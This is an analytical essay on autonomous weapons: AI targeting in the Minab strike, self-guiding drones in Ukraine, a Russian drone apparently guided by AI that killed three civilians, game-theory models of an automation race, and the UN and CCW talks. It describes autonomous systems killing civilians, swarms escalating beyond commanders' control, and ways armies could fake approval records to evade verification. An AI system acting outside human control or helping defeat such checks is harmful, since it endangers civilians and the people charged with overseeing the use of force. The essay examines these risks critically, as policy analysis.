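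In July, Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) described a bill on verifying AI-generated targets. For five years, commanders would have to check these targets against a non-AI source. Missile defence would be exempt, which fits the distinction between incoming missiles and buildings. But the bill might not have protected the school. People had listed the site years earlier, so it may not have counted as an AI-generated target. Even if it had, a commander could have "verified" it with the outdated database, which was itself a non-AI source. A rule that required a recent and independent source would have had a better chance of protecting the school.

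Several Senate bills would require some form of human control, but Just Security observes that they leave open how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require AI systems for the use of force to make no more errors than trained human operators. A system tested on accurate records could meet that standard and still recommend the school as a target when given inaccurate ones.

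Hegseth has described the campaign in reassuring terms, telling senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," according to a CNN story carried by the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ. As far as anyone knows, humans did make the decision at Minab, but they were working from a false record, so his statement offers little reassurance even if it is true.

Campaigners draw the opposite conclusion. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Common Dreams that focusing solely on "maximum lethality", Hegseth's phrase, is incompatible with protecting civilians. In a joint statement quoted in ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty*, Amnesty International and Access Now said they worry about how AI changes military operations as well as about malfunctions. The facts of Minab fit this concern better than they fit Hegseth's reassurance. Palantir may be right that nothing in its software failed,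 but more than 150 people still died. However, the main remedies seem to be current records and people whose job is to look for civilians, and an army could have both while still using Maven.

### Why drones in Ukraine finish attacks alone

In Ukraine the pressure to automate comes mainly from jamming. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels, so a jammer near the target has an advantage over a distant pilot. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 100 metres away, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 10,000 times as strong. The pilot therefore tends to lose the picture in the last seconds, when it is most needed.

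Jamming also disrupts satellite navigation. Some Russian drones navigate by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Another reason armies want drones without pilots is that drone pilots have become prime targets.

Both armies in Ukraine now use drones that sometimes complete the final seconds of an attack alone, along a front of about 800 miles, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026). Usually a pilot picks the target and the drone locks on to it. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, an army would need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. This is probably the best evidence from either war that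 automation brings a military advantage, and it comes from drones whose targets are still chosen by a person.

Drones that also choose the target are much rarer. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which a manufacturer sent ten quadcopters towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. Those instructions would have applied equally to a medic or a soldier trying to surrender. The test was a one-off, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that armies have so far used machine vision on a large scale only for the final approach, after an operator has chosen the target.

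### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone, which looks like a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026), in the *New York Times* article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that people had programmed the drone to go to the station. Once it was close, it was to pick its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks.

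Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way to its targets, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

Ukrainian investigators give several reasons for thinking that nobody was steering the drone. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones of this kind that they recovered had cameras but no antennas, and contained small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The Russians had not encrypted the computers, so the investigators could see the stored terrain pictures and code that showed which objects the drones were trained to attack.

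The code is the strongest part of this evidence, because a drone that flew to fixed coordinates would also be silent and need no antenna. Nvidia confirmed the make of the computers from photographs, but those computers came from two other drones, and Meduza points out that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. The people who read the code were Ukrainians investigating an enemy's weapon. Their conclusion is probably right, but no outsider has published a check of it.

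Even if it is right, whether the machine selected the target depends on what counts as the target. A Russian officer could argue that people selected the petrol station and the drone chose only where to hit it. An opponent could answer that the drone was searching for a propane tank and no person had specified which one.

The three people died because the drone flew into a wall on the way, not because it mistook them for something else. A drone that could not choose targets could have hit the same wall, so the deaths are better evidence of poor flying over a city than of poor target selection.

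### What a pilot could have changed

A pilot with a working video link could have seen the apartment building and climbed or turned away. If the drone was flying at 100 kilometres an hour and the wall came into view 300 metres ahead, the pilot would have had about 11 seconds to react. A pilot who noticed people sheltering could have brought the drone down somewhere empty.

But the pilot might also have flown on and hit the propane tanks, which could have killed more people. A human in control protects civilians only if that person wants to protect them. In 2025, UN investigators concluded that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians in the Kherson region with drones whose pilots could see them on video.

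The link might also have failed, since a defended city is likely to have jammers. That leaves the decisions people made before launch. The petrol station was a fixed target, so the planners had plenty of time. They could have chosen a military target or a route that avoided the apartment building. If they insisted on hitting the station, they could have marked one tank on a photograph for the drone to find.

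Local air defence officials say that Russia has tested such drones in Zaporizhzhia on pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations and on military recruitment centres. It is unclear why Russia chose these targets, but tests on fixed objects may be preparation for attacks on moving ones.

Some experts think that weapons should eventually be required to carry AI, because a shell can't detect what it is about to hit. AI could save lives if it recognised people and broke off the attack. The investigators describe software that recognised targets, but none of the accounts mentions software that recognised people to avoid, so the experts' argument applies to a weapon that could be built rather than the one that flew into the wall.

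Campaigners against autonomous weapons can fairly cite Zaporizhzhia as a case in which nobody could intervene. The attack would have been illegal under the ICRC's proposed rules for two reasons, because a petrol station is not military by nature and because civilians were nearby. But attacking a civilian petrol station is already illegal, whether a person or a machine chooses the target. The proposed rules would go further by also banning the attack if the drone had been looking for army lorries in the same street.

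The city has put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, and people have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. This may protect the tanks, but a drone that can't find its target could still hit something else.

Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, called such drones "a risk for the whole world". Ukraine is also developing them. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently its defence minister, said it had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea in recent months. No deaths from those tests had been reported by late August.

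## Whether rival militaries can agree to slow down

Russia and Ukraine are both testing drones that choose their own targets, and each can cite the other's tests as a reason to continue. Officials elsewhere argue more generally that if rivals will automate their attacks anyway, a country that holds back changes nothing and may lose a war. Whether this argument holds depends on how each country would respond to the other, which game theorists study with small tables that score each combination of choices.

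### Two games

Suppose that countries A and B each decide whether a person must approve every attack on people, vehicles and buildings. The example leaves out missile defence, which hardly anyone wants to slow down, and the scores are invented. A country gains 5 points if it alone automates and loses 6 if only its rival does. If both automate, their gains in speed cancel out. Automation also causes wrong attacks and accidental clashes. A country loses 2 points from these if it automates alone, but each country loses 4 if both automate, because their machines then react to each other.

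| | B keeps approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A 0, B 0 | A −6, B +3 |
| A automates | A +3, B −6 | A −4, B −4 |

A does better by automating, whatever B does. It gets 3 instead of 0 if B keeps human approval, and −4 instead of −6 if B automates. B faces the same choice, so both automate and get −4, although both would have got 0 if they had kept human approval. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and it is the strongest form of the officials' claim.

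Now suppose that automating alone brings a gain of only 1 point instead of 5, and every other number stays the same.

| | B keeps approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A 0, B 0 | A −6, B −1 |
| A automates | A −1, B −6 | A −4, B −4 |

Each country now does best by copying the other. If both keep approval, neither has a reason to change, but they can also stay at −4 because each expects the other to automate. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*. With these scores, A should keep approval only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. At exactly two-thirds, either choice gives A an average score of −2.

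The difference matters for diplomacy. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, A learns from proof that B is holding back only that it can gain 3 points by automating. In the assurance game, the same proof gives A a good reason to hold back too.

Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma can still show restraint if they face each other for years. Suppose each score covers one year. A country that breaks an agreement gains 3 points in the first year, then loses 4 in every later year once its rival has done the same. Breaking the agreement therefore leaves the country worse off, unless it expects to win a war in the first year or to hide what it has done.

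### What a government has to believe about speed

The prisoner's dilemma fits a government that fully accepts Boyd's theory and expects large gains from being faster. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a debate in which a team of Harvard students took a similar view of American AI policy as a whole. They argued that technological inferiority was the most dangerous risk and that moving first was the best deterrent, so the country should not wait for legislation. Their opponents replied that speed alone does not produce security.

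The assurance game fits a government that only wants to keep its territory. Such a government gains little from being able to overrun a neighbour quickly, but could lose everything if the neighbour can overrun it. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) why governments like this may still arm against each other. He argued that they cooperate more easily when defence is stronger than attack, and when they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

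The officials overlook another possibility. Suppose the only country to automate still gains 1 point, but its slower rival loses 3 instead of 6. A country should then keep human approval even if its rival automates, because it would lose 3 points by keeping approval and 4 by automating too. A general should see the choice this way if approval takes thirty seconds out of four minutes and few targets escape in those thirty seconds.

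Field evidence gives some support to the more hopeful games. The British army's Asgard system reportedly cut targeting from hours to minutes while an officer still approved attacks, and the best-documented gain in Ukraine comes from drones whose targets people choose. But neither case measures how much more an army would gain by removing the person once everything else has been sped up, and which game fits depends largely on that gain.

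Governments can also misread each other. British officials expect little restraint from Russia and China. If Russian and Chinese officials expect equally little from Britain and its allies, all of them may automate even though each would have held back if it had trusted the others.

### Machines that react to each other

In both tables, automation does more harm when both sides adopt it. The argument comes largely from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), by the German physicist Jürgen Altmann and political scientist Frank Sauer. They imagine two hostile forces with swarms of autonomous weapons close to each other in a crisis. A swarm that waits for orders may not survive an attack, so each side programs its swarm to respond within seconds. Neither side will show the other its software, so nobody can test in advance how the swarms will interact. One swarm might mistake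 a reflection of sunlight for a missile launch and fire. The other would fire back, and a battle would be under way before any commander knew why.

They compare this to a "flash crash", in which trading programs react to each other and drive prices down within minutes. After the American crash of May 2010, stock exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but militaries cannot undo the sinking of a ship.

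Suppose each side's machine takes two seconds to respond to the other's last move. They can exchange ten moves in 20 seconds, before an officer has finished reading the first alert. If people took five minutes for each response, ten moves would take 50 minutes, enough time to telephone the other side.

Altmann and Sauer also expect stronger pressure to strike first. Suppose a government thinks it would lose 20 points in a war if it attacks first and 60 if the enemy does. Attacking makes sense to it if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above one in three. If faster weapons make a surprise attack more destructive, so that it would lose 100 points if the enemy attacks first, that threshold falls to one in five. The enemy can make the same calculation, which gives each government more reason to fear the other.

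Michael Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019) examines the same danger. Leaders who believe they could lose a machine-speed war before they can respond may feel that they can't wait in a crisis. Horowitz is more cautious than Altmann and Sauer about how likely this is, partly because armed forces have good reasons of their own to avoid weapons they can't control.

Ships have carried automatic guns for decades without starting a war by accident, but those guns fire at objects approaching the ship and do not pursue anyone. A swarm that hunts launchers on enemy territory could start a much larger fight.

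A better objection is that speed can calm a crisis when it is used for warning rather than attack. In 1914, governments hurried to mobilise partly because each feared that the others were already ahead. A government whose software can show within minutes that the enemy's tanks are still in their barracks has less reason to act on a rumour. The same holds for a missile warning, if checking the software doesn't use up the time it saves. Armies could therefore speed up their sensors and still require a person to approve attacks.

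Uncrewed weapons can also make it easier for leaders to back down. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have killed about 150 people in return for an unmanned aircraft. But a government that risks only machines may be more willing to send them somewhere provocative.

No war has tested the escalation argument. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. One game with invented future weapons is weak evidence, but it shows that experienced people can escalate a conflict unintentionally. States listed miscalculation, escalation and "an emerging arms race" among their concerns in a UN resolution quoted in Stop Killer Robots'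 *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

### How to check that a person approved

In either game, an agreement works only if each side can tell whether the other is keeping it. A promise alone is weak evidence, because a country that secretly planned to automate would make the same promise to get its rival to keep human approval.

Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite pictures, but they can't tell from the outside of a drone whether it needs a person's approval, because the difference may be a setting in its software. An army could show inspectors a drone that asks for permission and install a different program after they leave. It also has a legitimate reason to keep the code secret, since an enemy who knows how a drone recognises tanks can work out how to hide them. A News notes that even after an attack, public information does not always show how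 far humans were involved.

Wreckage sometimes helps show whether a drone operated without human control. Ukrainian investigators, for example, recovered Russian drones with unencrypted code and no antennas. But an army that wanted to cheat on an agreement could encrypt the code and fit an antenna.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking attacks instead of weapons in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). An army would record what the operator saw and did in each attack and keep the record secret. It would immediately give an international body a short code computed from the record. If anyone later altered the record, the code would no longer match. If another country alleged that a machine had acted alone, the army could show investigators that one record, and they could compare it with the code.

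This could work well for random checks. If one attack in ten had no real approval, investigators who opened 50 records chosen at random would have about a 1 in 200 chance of finding no violations. The times in the records would also show whether the operator had looked at the target for 20 seconds or half an hour. But an army could invent a false record before computing the code, or leave an attack out. Investigators would need other evidence of what happened, and a country losing a war might refuse to open any records.

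Limits on target types, area and duration are easier to observe, at least in part. A drone with a 20-minute battery can't search for six hours, and outsiders can often establish where it struck and what it hit. If a treaty let autonomous weapons attack only tanks and one of them struck a bakery lorry, that would look like a violation. The army could say that a human pilot had made the mistake, so investigators would still need the record of the attack. The limits would do some good even if nobody could prove a violation, because an army that followed them would make fewer dangerous mistakes.

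Rules of conduct need even less inspection. In 1972, when their warships often harassed each other, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea. Among other things, it forbade simulated attacks on the other side's ships. Each navy could see for itself whether the other was complying, and the two met every year to discuss problems. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems. For example, rivals could keep armed drones a set distance apart and require them to turn away when challenged. That would address accidental clashes, but not what the drones may do once a war has begun.

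A treaty with no inspection can fail badly. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 ban on such weapons. The incidents agreement had a better chance because both navies wanted to avoid collisions and any breach was visible. For autonomous weapons, rules on visible behaviour are probably the easiest place to start, while a ban on the software itself would depend most on trust between rivals.

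Checking can help even when it is slow. In the assurance game, suppose A would discover B's cheating early enough to catch up, and so lose 4.5 points instead of 6 for being the slower side. A would then need to believe only that the chance of B's restraint is above one in three. Some British officials want to hold in reserve the power to remove the person "when required". That power would also help A catch up, but it would give B less reason to believe A's promise.

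### The vote in New York

On 29 October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution urging states to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. According to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

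Such resolutions have passed easily for several years. The full Assembly usually votes in December on what its committee has approved.

| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

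The number of states voting in favour has hardly changed, but the opposition has grown. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). The United States and Israel have since joined them.

The 163 votes show that most governments want rules, but many of those governments have no advanced weapons programme to give up. The resolution is not binding, and it does not show which game the major powers think they are playing, because a government in an assurance game would also refuse to commit itself if it expected others to cheat.

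China's position is the hardest to interpret. It favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", wording that Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described to Excélsior as calculated ambiguity. China could be waiting for assurance from the other powers or delaying while it develops its own weapons.

### What Washington and Moscow oppose

The United States holds that the law of war already contains the necessary prohibitions and regulations, so states should spell out how it applies. AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021) reported that the United States had proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead of a treaty. Two years later a State Department spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that states first had to agree on the existing law, and that negotiations would probably fail while they disagreed so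 fundamentally about what they were negotiating.

That was a reasonable objection in 2023, but it is weaker now. In September 2026 the CCW expert group agreed on a description of autonomous weapons and a passage about human judgment and control. The American delegate praised both, according to a transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, but wanted more time to work out how the law applies in detail and when armies must review modified systems. These are serious questions for weapons whose software may change every month. But in October the United States proposed spending five years on these questions and producing only a non-binding instrument.

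Russia's delegate went further, telling the same meeting that Russia saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. If each state decides for itself what control means, rivals can learn little from a state's promise to keep it.

Before accepting the experts' report, Russia and the United States were also among the states that weakened its widely supported provisions, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design or development. Traceability, the ability to reconstruct how an attack happened, would have been an obvious starting point for a system of records. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

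The United States and Russia have resisted more than treaties. In December 2025, both voted against a resolution that arranged informal talks on military AI, which the General Assembly adopted by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. In September 2026, however, the American delegate suggested that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the law to autonomous weapons, to build confidence. That could help in an assurance game if governments described their real procedures, but no government would have to take part or prove that its account was true.

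### "Negotiate", "develop" and "elaborate"

The CCW's Review Conference, which takes place every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, a demand no other state supported. The CCW decides by consensus, so one objection was enough to halt the meeting.

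Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations. According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti, supporters of a treaty wanted 25 days of talks in 2027, over three sessions. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favour of a treaty during the week.

Reports conflict on the positions of France and Germany. IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, lists them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays the Guardian, lists both among the countries that opposed a new binding law. In September the French delegate said that France could accept a mandate to negotiate a "future instrument", but did not say whether it should be binding. A government can want negotiations and still prefer a voluntary text, which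 may explain the conflicting reports.

The conference finished before dawn on 21 November. Its president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" and states had settled on "develop" instead, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, gives the new word as "elaborate". Both are probably translations of the French *élaborer*, which can mean either.

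The change of verb matters because a mandate to "negotiate" would have signalled that states meant to conclude an agreement, and treaty supporters wanted a binding one. Under the weaker wording, delegates can draft a full text and still disagree about whether it is a treaty. The expert group will work through 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. The group must still decide by consensus, so a state that opposes a treaty can block one in 2028 as easily as it did this year.

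The mandate also contains little about the military race. It directs the experts to the law of war, but two swarms that destroy each other by mistake over an empty sea might start a war without breaking that law. The experts may also work on "other possible measures", which could include something like an incidents agreement if states want one.

### Half full or half empty

Thöni and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, both called the outcome a "significant achievement" after more than ten years of discussion. Nakamitsu added that one could see the glass as half full or half empty, and said a binding treaty remained possible. She was disappointed, however, that procedural quarrels had kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the convention's existing rules.

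The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that one campaigner told NPR the deal was a "nothing burger". Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, expected autonomous weapons to spread in the meantime.

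The president has a point, because the group's old mandate was to list "elements" of a possible instrument and the new one is to produce the instrument itself. The United States also made a concession by accepting two years and an undecided legal form, since it had wanted five years and a voluntary result. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans had looked for a compromise while Russia deliberately obstructed the talks. But the campaigners are right about the main weakness, which is that no government has promised to accept any limits beyond those it already accepts.

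### Talks without a veto

States that want a treaty have ways around the consensus rule. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to Article 8 of the CCW, under which any party can propose a new protocol. If a majority of the 128 parties (at least 65) agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 70 parties in favour of negotiations, so there may already be enough. Some of those 70 might still refuse to bypass Russia and the United States.

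Talks under Article 8 of the CCW could produce a new protocol, while negotiations through the General Assembly, which decides by vote, could produce a separate treaty. States bypassed an earlier deadlock in 2008, when they banned cluster munitions without the United States, Russia or China.

India, Japan and South Korea want the talks to stay in the CCW because it includes the major military powers. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, also warned against moving them, saying that competing forums could deepen divisions between states.

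Recent withdrawals from weapons treaties support their worry. In 2025 Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the ban on anti-personnel mines. All of them cited the threat from Russia, which had joined neither treaty. Countries far from such a rival have much less reason to leave. A treaty among willing states could therefore still stop many armies from acquiring autonomous weapons, though it would do less where rivals are racing fastest to get them.

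The United States and China could also deal with each other directly. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not arrange for inspections. Antena 3 reports that, according to the United States, human control over autonomous weapons came up between Trump and Xi during the week of the Geneva conference. An understanding between the two countries would not bind Russia, but it would cover the rivalry that American officials cite most often when they explain why they can't slow down.
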